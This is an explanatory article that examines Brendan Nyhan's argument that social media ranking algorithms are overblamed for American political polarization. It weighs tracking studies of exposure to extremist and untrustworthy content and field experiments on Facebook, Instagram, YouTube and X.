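# Brendan Nyhan's view that algorithms are overblamed for political polarization

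## What Nyhan argues and what he concedes

Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, thinks claims that social media algorithms have helped to divide the United States go well beyond the evidence. Many American politicians, journalists and scholars believe such claims. The fullest statement of his position is *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), which Nature published as a Perspective, a format in which researchers argue a case from existing studies. In it, he and four co-authors quote the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who wrote in The New York Times in 2018 that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". They also quote the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who wrote in The Atlantic in 2022 that Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and a few other platforms had "unwittingly dissolved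 the mortar of trust" that held American democracy together.

Nyhan co-directs Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that surveys experts and the public about the state of American democracy. He has also worked with the industry he writes about. His CV lists a $100,000 research award from Facebook in 2019 for a study of fact-checking on WhatsApp in India. It also lists several papers from the Meta election studies, in which outside academics and Meta staff ran experiments and analyzed data on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. That collaboration gave him data that few outside researchers have had.

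The dispute concerns ranking algorithms, the software that orders posts in a user's feed. They usually rank posts by predicted engagement, the estimated likelihood that the user will like, comment on or share a post. Computer scientists call such software a recommender system, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. A reverse-chronological feed instead shows the newest posts first. "Recommendations" here means content that platforms show from accounts or channels the user has not chosen to follow. "Exposure" means what a person actually sees. Most exposure leaves no public trace, so counts of likes and shares measure it poorly.

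Budak and colleagues reconstruct the case against algorithms this way: platforms want engagement, and posts that are inflammatory or match a user's politics get more of it than average, so the algorithms push such posts at users. Nyhan's main counterargument is audience demand, users' own wish to see a kind of content, which they show by searching for it, subscribing to it, following it or clicking links to it. If a man subscribes to an extremist channel and then watches its videos, the order of his feed does little to explain why he watches them.

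Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one, while issue polarization is the distance between partisans' positions on policy. American surveys have long asked people to rate partisans on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). *Political Sectarianism in America* (Finkel, Bail and colleagues, 2020), a review that Nyhan co-wrote, reports that ratings of the other side fell from 48 in the 1970s to 20 by 2020, while ratings of one's own side stayed between 70 and 75. The review found only equivocal evidence that the public had moved apart on policy. The change to explain is therefore mostly growing dislike of the other side, and findings about what people see online can't explain it without evidence of how that content affects them.

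### How the view developed

In early 2018, Americans were still arguing over whether fake news and Russian bots had won the 2016 election for Donald Trump. Nyhan cited research in his New York Times column *Fake News and Bots May Be Worrisome* (2018) finding that campaign messages rarely change votes. He gave readers three things to check before believing a claim of mass persuasion: how many people saw the material, whether those people were open to persuasion, and what share of their news it made up. For example, Russian bots had tweeted 2.1 million times before the election, but their tweets drew only 0.5 percent of the views of election-related tweets.

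Checking whether fake news reached persuadable people is a good test of whether it changed votes, but not of whether it increased polarization. A committed Republican who read invented stories about Hillary Clinton was never going to vote for her, but the stories may well have made that reader despise Democrats more. Nyhan closed the column by granting that fake news and bots "can mislead and polarize citizens".

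In a 2019 Medium essay, *Why Fears of Fake News Are Overhyped*, Nyhan reversed the usual account of cause and effect, writing that polarization has created a demand for misinformation that fake news meets. False statements by elected officials worried him more, because officials dominate news coverage and hold the powers of government. He still acknowledged several risks. The few people who read fake news may be unusually active in politics and especially influential in party primaries. In his own research, reading a single fake article had no measurable effect on feelings toward the other party, but he thought effects might build up over time. He also counted YouTube's algorithms among the open problems, though he called the idea that the site radicalizes large numbers of viewers a conjecture. He thought it relied on anecdotes about people who became extremists and ignored the great majority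 of viewers who did not.

In the 2020 review, Finkel, Nyhan and thirteen colleagues wrote that social media companies had made partisan hostility worse. They argued that algorithms that tailor content to maximize each user's engagement help posts that arouse anger or fear to spread within politically uniform networks. They also noted that scholars disagree about whether the sites polarize users, and they doubted that adjusting algorithms to show people more from the other side would help. Joint authorship is weak evidence of what any one of fifteen people believed, but Nyhan did put his name to a more serious charge against engagement ranking than he was willing to make three years later.

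Nyhan co-led one of the Meta election studies, which reduced what users saw from like-minded sources (friends, pages and groups whose estimated political leaning matches the user's) and found no measurable change in political attitudes. Reason's *Our News Feeds, Ourselves* (2023) quotes the team's conclusion that algorithmic changes "do not seem to offer a simple solution". In *Facebook scores your politics with a number*, an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, host Ethan Zuckerman asked Nyhan whether this meant that social media is hard to fix or that it has less effect on people's politics than many suppose. "I think the latter," Nyhan replied. In the second part of the interview he went further, saying "we're not polarized because of social media." He suggested that people think otherwise because the platforms display the most engaged and least representative partisans, and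 onlookers conclude that the platforms made them that way.

Nyhan had doubts about mass persuasion as early as 2018, so he changed his emphasis more than his views. The experiments with Meta are the most likely reason for the change.

### Three claims in the Nature Perspective

The Perspective followed in June 2024. Budak and colleagues wrote it against three beliefs that they find in public debate:

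- Average exposure to misinformation is high and growing, so that a large part of the population sees it often.
- Platforms' algorithms, more than users' deliberate searching, drive this exposure.
- Correlations between exposure on social media and bad outcomes, polarization among them, reflect cause and effect.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. If only one user in a hundred ever saw an extremist video, but all of those users reached it through a recommendation, exposure would be rare and algorithms would still be to blame for it. If misinformation were everywhere because people liked it and looked for it, algorithms would deserve little of the blame, and polarization might still rise.

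These questions require different evidence. Researchers can use records of what people visit and watch to measure how common exposure is. To learn whether ranking or demand produced it, they must also know how each person reached the item, or change the ranking and see what happens. To learn whether exposure makes people dislike the other party, they need studies that measure attitudes, preferably experiments.

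Budak and colleagues word the belief about cause and effect in two ways. In the list, it concerns how people read correlations. In the abstract, it is that social media is "a primary cause" of problems such as polarization. They answer anyone who treats a correlation as proof well, but leave open how large a part social media plays. They come close to admitting this when they write that questions about the total effect of social media on society are probably unanswerable, as they would be for television. By that standard, Nyhan's flat statement to Zuckerman also goes beyond what anyone can show.

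The Perspective discusses polarization as an outcome but covers only false and extremist content. Its table of possible harms lists "divisive content", with growing polarization on policy issues as the example, and marks it as outside the paper's scope. Yet an accurate clip of an opponent behaving badly could make viewers angrier at the other party without exposing them to any misinformation. Low exposure to falsehood is therefore weak evidence of whether feeds polarize people.

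The authors make a stronger claim about algorithms in a box of recommendations than in their main text. In the box, they write that "Audience demand, not algorithms, is the most important factor" in explaining why people see false and extremist posts. In the main text, they argue that the evidence for large algorithmic effects on attitudes and behaviour is more limited than public debate implies, and that the debate has neglected audience demand. They add that none of the findings they review rules out algorithmic effects. They also accept that demand and algorithms are hard to disentangle because of a feedback loop in which users' behaviour shapes the recommendations they later receive.

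If the two are that hard to separate, nobody can yet confidently rank one above the other for social media as a whole. The authors also put demand first in the main text, both for harmful content in general and for fringe content on YouTube among American audiences. But there they offer the ranking as their reading of particular studies and follow it with these caveats. They can defend that guarded version, but not the one in the box, where they state the ranking as settled fact.

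### An older explanation for polarization

Nyhan traces American polarization to causes that long predate the internet. He told Reimagining the Internet that American politics has usually been partisan and bitter, as it was in the late nineteenth century, and that the calmer decades after the Second World War were the exception. That calm depended on the two parties keeping race off the national agenda, an arrangement he does not want to bring back. It left each party internally divided, in what Nyhan calls almost a four-party system. The Democrats, for example, included both southern segregationists and northern liberals. The civil rights revolution of the 1960s broke the arrangement, and over the following decades the country returned to two opposed camps.

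Political scientists call this process sorting. Finkel and colleagues report that by 2020 about 87 percent of Black women were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 78 percent of white evangelicals were Republicans or leaned Republican. Liberals and conservatives, once spread across both parties, had separated almost completely. When ideology, religion, race and place all line up with party, opponents start to seem like strangers. House and presidential votes also aligned more closely, with the correlation between the Democratic shares in contested districts rising from 0.54 in the 1970s to 0.94 by the 2010s. Politicians moved apart on ideology more clearly than voters did, and many adopted the language of moral outrage that had served the Republican leader Newt Gingrich well in the 1980s and 1990s. Partisan talk radio and cable news grew over the same years. Facebook didn't introduce its News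 Feed until 2006, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Public Discourse Gets Wrong About Social Media Misinformation*.

Nyhan takes a similar view of political falsehood. Asterisk's *Scapegoating the Algorithm* quotes him as writing that there was never a "golden age" of fact-based debate, and that there is no systematic evidence that misperceptions are more common now than in the past.

A comparison of nine Western democracies between 1975 and 2017, which Finkel and colleagues cite, gives Nyhan some further support. Feelings toward opposing partisans cooled by about six points a decade in the United States but hardly changed, on average, in the other eight countries. People in all nine use much the same platforms, so the platforms alone cannot explain the American trend. But most of the period predates those platforms, and an average over four decades could hide a change in the last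 decade.

The historical argument has the same weakness. Websites that opened in the 2000s cannot have started a decline that began in the 1970s, but they may have steepened it or kept it from levelling off. Dislike of the other party first outweighed affection for one's own in 2012, when Facebook and Twitter already had large audiences. A steady decline would eventually have reached that point anyway, so one cannot tell from the date alone whether social media contributed. Nyhan told Zuckerman that the data do not fit a story in which politics was fairly calm until social media arrived. He is right, but few careful critics rely on that story. The Atlantic article that the Perspective disputes describes social media as amplifying polarization, which implies that polarization already existed.

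### Concessions and proposals

Nyhan accepts that ranking matters. The Perspective says that algorithms "indisputably shape the content people see", and in the 2023 interview he explained why choice and ranking are hard to separate. Users choose whom to follow and what to read and respond to, but the platform influences both choices by suggesting accounts it expects them to like and by moving posts up or down the feed. Either step may expose people to more like-minded company than they would have found alone. He also told Reimagining the Internet that recommendations from accounts users do not follow were becoming a larger part of feeds, and that TikTok barely has a following structure. This concession has become more important because the argument from audience demand is strongest when users pick the accounts in their feeds, and platforms increasingly fill those feeds themselves.

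He does not want to abolish ranking, though. He found the social network Mastodon "virtually unusable" because he follows many accounts and relies on an algorithm to bring the interesting posts to the top.

Budak and colleagues also limit their case in time and place. They write that problems may have been more severe before Facebook responded to criticism after the 2016 election and YouTube did so in 2019. Tufekci published her warning in March 2018, so YouTube data from 2020 cannot show that she was wrong about the site at the time. Budak and colleagues also expect false and extremist content to be more common in countries outside the United States and Western Europe, where there is little research and platforms make less effort. In 2020 Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, but only 13 percent of those hours went to countries other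 than the United States.

Nyhan regards some harms as acute. He told Reimagining the Internet that misinformation helped to power the attempt to overturn the 2020 election and contributed to vaccine hesitancy during the pandemic. He would direct attention to such cases and to the small share of users who account for most exposure to false or extremist content. He cites a former head of Facebook's civic team, who proposed that platforms manage for the 99th percentile of exposure. A company can truthfully report that harmful posts make up a tiny fraction of what its users see, even when a small group sees a great many of them and organizes around them. The Perspective calls for measurements that would reveal this. It also calls for holding platforms accountable for the tools that serve such an audience, including subscriptions and payments to creators, even when demand for extremist videos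 comes from the users themselves.

The authors also ask platforms to open their data to outside researchers. They suggest using secure facilities like the one where approved scholars work with confidential US census records, and adding field experiments run jointly by academics and companies. Nyhan told Zuckerman that he was not ready to recommend a series of fixes because "I don't think we know what the problems are". His third concern is politicians and journalists who spread falsehoods to far larger audiences than the original posts reach. The Perspective recommends discouraging them but hardly explains how. Nyhan thought that platforms were right to remove Trump after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, and that the removal clearly cut his reach, but he called the power to do so "tremendously dangerous" and wants companies to use it only as a last resort. He has more hope of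 reforming political institutions to withstand polarization than of reducing it.

Nyhan appears to have held to this position. His curriculum vitae lists talks under the Perspective's title at Arizona State University in December 2025 and at George Washington University in March 2026. At Yale in October 2025, he presented work on a different ranking method, which promotes sources with politically mixed audiences. According to the work's title, this method improves the quality of a news feed without reducing engagement.

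## Evidence from tracking what people read and watch

Nyhan's claim that few people see much false or extremist content relies on tracking studies. Researchers record the pages people visit or the posts that appear in their feeds, and compare these with lists of sources that fact-checkers, academics or watchdog groups consider untrustworthy or extremist. Some researchers recruit volunteers who install tracking software, while others use a ratings company's panel or a platform's own logs. The lists usually cover whole sites or channels, so opening an accurate weather report on a listed site still counts as exposure.

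### How much people see

In 2017 Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. Budak and colleagues compare this with an estimate that the posts made up about 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their Facebook news feeds, or one in 25,000 items. The two figures are compatible because a person counts as reached after a single post. The share of the feed is the better guide to whether the trolls could have persuaded millions of voters.

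The choice of denominator can also make a problem look small. Budak and colleagues report that 490 untrustworthy websites received 5.9 percent of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election, and that fake news sites made up only 0.1 percent of Americans' media diet, a total that includes television. The figures differ partly because the studies used different lists of sites, but also because they divided by very different totals. Visits to news sites are the better total for studying where Americans get their political information, because they leave out entertainment.

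People see very different amounts of this content, which an average doesn't show. During and just after the 2016 campaign, 1 percent of Twitter users accounted for 80 percent of exposures to links from dubious websites. The average user in that group therefore saw about 396 times as many of these links as the average user outside it. This concentration explains why Nyhan wants platforms to focus on heavy consumers, though the figures don't show why those users see so many of the links.

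Nyhan co-wrote two studies published in 2026 that use Meta's logs from the 2020 election. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 49 networks of accounts whose operators hid who they were. An American marketing firm, Rally Forge, ran one of them using fake profiles that posed as ordinary citizens. The networks reached at least 37 million Facebook users, or 15 percent of the site's active American adults, but those users saw on average fewer than five of the networks' posts in eight months. Among study participants who saw any of the posts in the 41 days before the election, the posts made up an average of 0.3 percent of the political content they viewed. One percent of users accounted for 55 percent of the views of these posts on Facebook and 96 percent on Instagram.

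Three of the 49 networks accounted for more than 70 percent of the people reached, largely because ordinary users unconnected to the networks reshared their posts. Someone who sees a post because a cousin shared it has not sought it out. David Rothschild, another co-author of the Perspective, said in Knowledge at Wharton that the people who see false and radical content are those who look for it. The finding is some evidence against such a broad claim, although posts from a deceptive network need not be false or radical.

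The other study, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), measured exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney summarizes the results in *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (UTS, 2026). Such sources supplied 1.1 percent of what the median Facebook user saw. But 23 percent of users, about 53 million accounts, received nearly 80 percent of this content. The average person in that group saw about 13 times as much of it as the average person outside the group, a far smaller gap than on Twitter in 2016.

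Fifty-three million accounts are too many to call a fringe, but a much smaller group was heavily exposed. For the most exposed 2.5 percent of users, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60 percent of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. Nyhan's description of a small, motivated minority fits this group better than it fits the whole audience for such sources on Facebook.

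### Nyhan's YouTube study

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, tracked 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. They surveyed 4,000 people, including extra people who used YouTube heavily or had earlier expressed resentment toward women or Black Americans, and offered to pay anyone who installed a browser extension. The extension logged every page a participant opened and saved a copy of each YouTube page, so the researchers could see which videos the site recommended and whether the participant subscribed to the channel. They weighted the results to resemble the adult population.

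The researchers combined several existing lists into 290 extremist channels, such as the white supremacist David Duke's, and 322 "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. Joe Rogan's was the most prominent alternative channel. Only 6.1 percent of participants watched any extremist video, and 15.4 percent watched any alternative one. Of all participants, 0.6 percent accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. That is about seven people in a sample of this size, and the margin of error runs up to 4.6 percent. The Perspective gives 6.3 percent of users for about the same share of exposure, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that only 6.1 percent watched any extremist video. Mainstream news viewing was also concentrated, with 3.8 percent of participants accounting for 80 percent of views.

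Nyhan has described such numbers in different ways. He presented early results from the same project in a Washington Post article, excerpted in Election Law Blog's *Brendan Nyhan for WaPo*. More than 9 percent of 915 participants had watched a video from an extremist or white supremacist channel, and he called the levels of exposure "alarming". The Perspective cites almost the same figure, fewer than 10 percent of YouTube viewers, as a sign that exposure is infrequent.

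The people who watched the most extremist videos tended to hold resentful views already. The researchers had 851 participants' answers to a 2018 survey on attitudes toward women and Black Americans. People who scored high on hostile sexism, for example by agreeing that women who lose fairly to men complain of discrimination, watched far more. The researchers' model predicts about five seconds of extremist videos a week for someone with the lowest score and 51 minutes for someone with the highest, though with a wide margin of error. People with more racial resentment also watched more, but this association did not hold once the researchers took hostile sexism into account.

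People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 percent of the views of extremist videos. Viewers came to these videos from a page outside YouTube 47 percent of the time, sometimes from fringe sites such as Gab and 4chan. But outside pages also preceded 41 percent of the views of videos that were neither news nor political fringe, so outside links distinguish extremist viewing less than the paper's title suggests.

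Recommendations played a smaller part. Budak and colleagues report that only 0.4 percent of the recommendations in the study led to extremist channels. Chen and colleagues also counted "rabbit holes", in which a participant followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without being subscribed to any channel of that type. These made up 0.01 percent of video visits but happened to 3 percent of participants, and 1 percent of participants reached an extremist channel this way. If those rates held for all American adults, more than 7 million people would have gone down a rabbit hole in about five months, and more than 2 million would have reached an extremist channel.

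People who subscribed to no extremist channel received 55 percent of the recommendations to extremist videos and accounted for 51 percent of the times someone followed one. They far outnumbered subscribers, so each of them saw few of these recommendations.

In *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview for the research network EGAP, Nyhan said that viewers are "largely seeking out this content". He does not think this absolves YouTube of responsibility. In the University of Exeter's *Subscriptions drive views of extremist videos on YouTube, study shows*, he said the site hosts the content free of charge and is "funneling it to subscribers in ways that are of great concern".

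The study may understate the audience for the listed channels, most of which belong to the far right. Even after weighting, 51 percent of the people who installed the extension were Democrats and only 20 percent were Republicans, according to an earlier version of the paper (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022). The extension also missed everything participants watched on their phones.

### Other evidence for demand

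In a larger study, *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) followed the desktop browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019, a period that includes YouTube's 2019 changes. Of the views of far-right videos, 41 percent came from outside links, 36 percent from another YouTube video and 8 percent from the YouTube homepage. Video pages and the homepage both display recommendations, but the data do not include what YouTube recommended, so its algorithm could have prompted anything from none to about 44 percent of these views. Here too, outside links were about as common a route to centrist videos, accounting for 40 percent of views.

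If recommendations were drawing people step by step toward the far right, far-right videos should be more common late in a viewing session, or in long sessions. The researchers found neither pattern. They also found that YouTube's far-right viewers were about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites. Both results favor the explanation that people watch far-right videos because they already want them, although a drift over many months would not show up within one session.

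In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts to try to separate the effect of users' preferences from the effect of YouTube's recommendations. Four bots first watched the same 60 videos a real person had watched, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations instead, with one choosing the top video in the sidebar, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video.

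The researchers repeated this for 125 people, most of whom had watched a lot of far-right content. On average, the bots that followed recommendations saw videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched, and the gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost completely disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, though a few remained on the homepage.

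The comparison between bots and real users is good evidence that by 2023 YouTube was not pushing its most partisan desktop users toward more extreme videos. But a bot that picks suggestions at random doesn't behave like a person who scans twenty and chooses the most inflammatory. The real viewing histories also included videos that people had found through recommendations, so the gap between person and bot reflects more than people's own tastes.

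Other research is less favorable to YouTube. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* describes a test in which recommendations to very right-wing simulated users grew more extreme as they kept clicking. The change was tiny, from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1. In their *Systematic review* (2022), Muhsin Yesilada and Stephan Lewandowsky found that six of seven studies implicated the recommender in leading users to extremist content. Judging by its figures, one of the six appears to be the early report from Nyhan's own project. Much of the disagreement arises because it is easier to show that recommendations can lead to extremist videos than to show that many people follow them there.

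Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the far right, after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Budak and colleagues report that this had no discernible effect on overall consumption of fringe content, because users moved to similar sites. This is strong evidence that people who had already chosen Parler wanted such content, but it does not explain how they came to want it. Supply also matters. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) reports that when platforms banned individual influencers, they lost attention across the internet as a whole.

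### From viewing habits to demand

A man who subscribed to an extremist channel in 2020 may have discovered it in 2017 through a YouTube recommendation. Chen and colleagues accept that recommendations may have introduced some viewers to such content, and deepened their resentment, even before the 2018 survey, so they make no causal claims. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* makes the same point about Chen and colleagues' evidence on subscriptions. Clicks are also an imperfect guide to what people say they want to see.

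YouTube said its 2019 changes halved the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation that they reached through recommendations. When Chen and colleagues published, no one had independently checked that figure against data on what people watched. If the figure is right, ranking had been a substantial cause of such viewing, and studies using data from 2020 and later started too late to measure it. The data from 2016 to 2019 cover the earlier period but don't include what YouTube recommended.

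An outside link is not clear proof of demand either. Chen and colleagues found that mainstream social networks, such as Facebook and Twitter, sent viewers to alternative channels unusually often. If Facebook's algorithm put the link at the top of someone's feed, the visit looks like demand in the YouTube data but began with another site's ranking.

The lists also miss misleading stories from sources that nobody has listed. In the 2026 study of Facebook and Instagram, a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had caught it twice, according to UTS. Those fact-checkers published only about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020. Even a respected newspaper can report accurately that a healthy doctor died soon after a vaccination and leave many readers believing that the vaccine killed him.

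Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured the importance of such stories in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024). They estimated that vaccine-skeptical content that fact-checkers had not flagged reduced Americans' willingness to be vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged content did. Flagged posts had a larger effect per view, but far more people saw the unflagged posts, many of which came from mainstream outlets. Watts also co-wrote the Perspective, where he and his colleagues concede that gaps in fact-checkers' coverage can lead researchers to underestimate exposure. The finding weakens the claim that people rarely see misleading content, at least on vaccines, but it supports Nyhan's complaint that the debate neglects the mainstream press's role.

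Most of these studies did not measure how people feel about the other party. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, did examine beliefs, pairing tracking data with repeated surveys during the 2020 election and the pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with any statistically significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. That supports Nyhan on misinformation, though not on polarization.

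## Experiments that change people's feeds

Tracking studies record what people see, but they can't show whether a different feed would have led those people to different views. To find out, researchers have to change the feed. They randomly give some volunteers an altered feed, leave the others' feeds unchanged, and later ask both groups the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so any later difference too large to be chance must come from the altered feed.

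That difference is an average, over a set period, for the people who took part. If an altered feed enraged one user in fifty and did nothing to the others, the average would hardly change. The platform also stays the same for everyone else, so the participants' friends and the politicians they follow post what they would have posted anyway. Clementson (2026) objects in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, an effect that experiments on individual readers miss.

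Researchers usually report a 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit their data. If the range includes zero, they have not detected an effect, but there may still be one, and the width of the range indicates how much they could have missed. They mostly measure effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. For comparison, affective polarization among American voters has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, according to a figure cited in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024). A shift of a few hundredths of a standard deviation may therefore equal a year or two of that trend.

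### Nyhan's experiment on Facebook

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first checked how far Facebook users live in echo chambers, as critics often say they do. In the summer of 2020 the median American user got 50.4 percent of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7 percent from sources that leaned the other way. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Political posts made up just 6.9 percent of what the median user saw.

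The researchers then ran an experiment with 23,377 users from September 24 to December 23, 2020. For about half of them, Facebook ranked all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feed, including posts that had nothing to do with politics. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2 percent of what this group saw, about a third less than the 53.7 percent in the comparison group. More of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning than from politically opposed ones. Users in this group were more likely than those in the comparison group to click, like or comment on the like-minded posts they did see, which fits Nyhan's emphasis on audience demand.

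None of the eight main measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization, changed detectably. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on any of the measures. At its historical rate, affective polarization takes almost six years to grow by 0.12, so the study could still have missed an effect large enough to matter. The 0.12 bound applies to estimates weighted to represent all Facebook users, which are less precise than unweighted ones. The unweighted results were very similar, and the researchers say they could have detected a change in affective polarization as small as 0.019 within the sample.

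This is strong evidence that cutting like-minded sources for three months does little to calm people down. It is weaker evidence about engagement ranking, because both groups kept Facebook's ranked feed. The change also removed little hostility from feeds, lowering uncivil posts from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of views, or by about one post a day. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they warn that an increase might inflame people more than a decrease calms them. They also could not measure the effects of earlier years of Facebook use, although they found no sign that the effect of the change depended on how long someone had been on the site.

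### The other Meta experiments

Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton University, led a more direct test of ranking. For three months around the 2020 election, his team studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram, giving some a reverse-chronological feed and leaving others with the usual one. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, describes a companion experiment that removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds and also found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions. The Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, introduces the findings with the remark that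 "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization".

Nyhan also co-wrote the study that deals most directly with misinformation. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues cut the content participants saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70 percent and found no measurable change in attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had seen a lot of such content before. The experiment ran for three months with nearly 16,000 users, according to UTS. But since most people see little from these sources, the researchers removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user typically saw in a day. The estimates for people who had seen a lot of this content were less precise.

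Allcott, Nyhan and their co-authors went further and paid people to stay off the platforms altogether. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on that platform. They paid 27 percent of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election and the rest $25 to stay away for one week, so the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away. People who left Facebook knew less about recent news and took less part in politics online. They also spent about eight more minutes a day on other social media apps, such as YouTube and Twitter.

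Affective polarization fell by 0.031 standard deviations among people who left Facebook, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.062 to almost exactly zero. Among those who left Instagram, it fell by 0.030, with an interval from a fall of 0.064 to a rise of 0.003. Taken alone, the Facebook result would just pass the usual test of statistical significance. But when many outcomes are tested, a few will pass by luck, so the researchers had committed in advance to a stricter standard, which this result did not meet. Allcott and colleagues call the effects close to zero. The effects look less negligible when compared with the historical trend, since affective polarization has taken about a year and a half to grow by 0.031 standard deviations and the treatment lasted only five weeks.

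Allcott and colleagues could rule out effects on issue polarization larger than 0.04 in either direction. An earlier experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, had found that leaving Facebook reduced issue polarization by 0.10. They suggest the results differ either because people hear so much about politics elsewhere during a presidential election that losing one source matters less, or because the two studies asked about different issues.

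### Why Nyhan expected small effects

Nyhan had reason to expect such results before Meta allowed these experiments. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had reviewed 49 field experiments in which American campaigns tried to persuade voters, for example by canvassing or sending mail. Their best estimate of the average effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and one more message competes with everything else they hear. Nyhan and colleagues explain their own result similarly, adding that social media supplies only a small part of most people's information. Like the evidence in Nyhan's 2018 column, though, the review is more informative about how people vote than about political hostility.

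In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and many co-authors, including Nyhan, removed political ads from some participants' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and a separate sample of Instagram users. The researchers found no detectable effect on polarization, political knowledge, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Parties aimed most presidential ads at their own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money, so many of the ads were never meant to persuade opponents.

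The experiment found no sign that Facebook ads changed the outcome, but here too, an effect too small to detect could make them a good buy for a campaign. A Cato Institute research brief based on the study puts the upper limit at 30 net votes for every $1,000 of extra spending, compared with an earlier estimate of 6 votes for television ads.

### Experiments on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the company's help. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed, which included posts from accounts they did not follow, and a chronological feed. That summer the researchers paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm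 on as well as off.

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. People who went from the chronological to the ranked feed ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on a combined index of views about policy and current events than those who kept the chronological feed (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25 percent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who didn't. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect. The index moved by only 0.017, although this comparison included three times as many people.

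The accounts that people followed help explain the difference. The ranked feed contained more posts from political activists, and participants who were new to it began to follow conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts it led them to, and so still sees their posts.

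This is a problem for Nyhan's argument from audience demand, because X's algorithm helped produce the follows that count as signs of demand. Gauthier and colleagues think the same process may explain why the chronological feed had no detectable effect on attitudes in the Meta experiment, because participants kept the friends and pages they had gathered over years of ranked feeds.

Switching the algorithm on or off did not detectably change affective polarization or party allegiance. On an index combining the two, the estimates were −0.004 for switching it on and 0.002 for switching it off. Issue polarization may have grown, since Republicans and independents moved right while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably. The researchers also caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed might respond differently from other users.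 They were older and better educated, and although the researchers adjusted for such traits, they could not adjust for unmeasured ones, such as a desire for control.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues report a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A large language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and a browser extension moved those posts up or down the feed. People who saw fewer of them felt about two degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree feeling thermometer, while people who saw more felt about two degrees colder.

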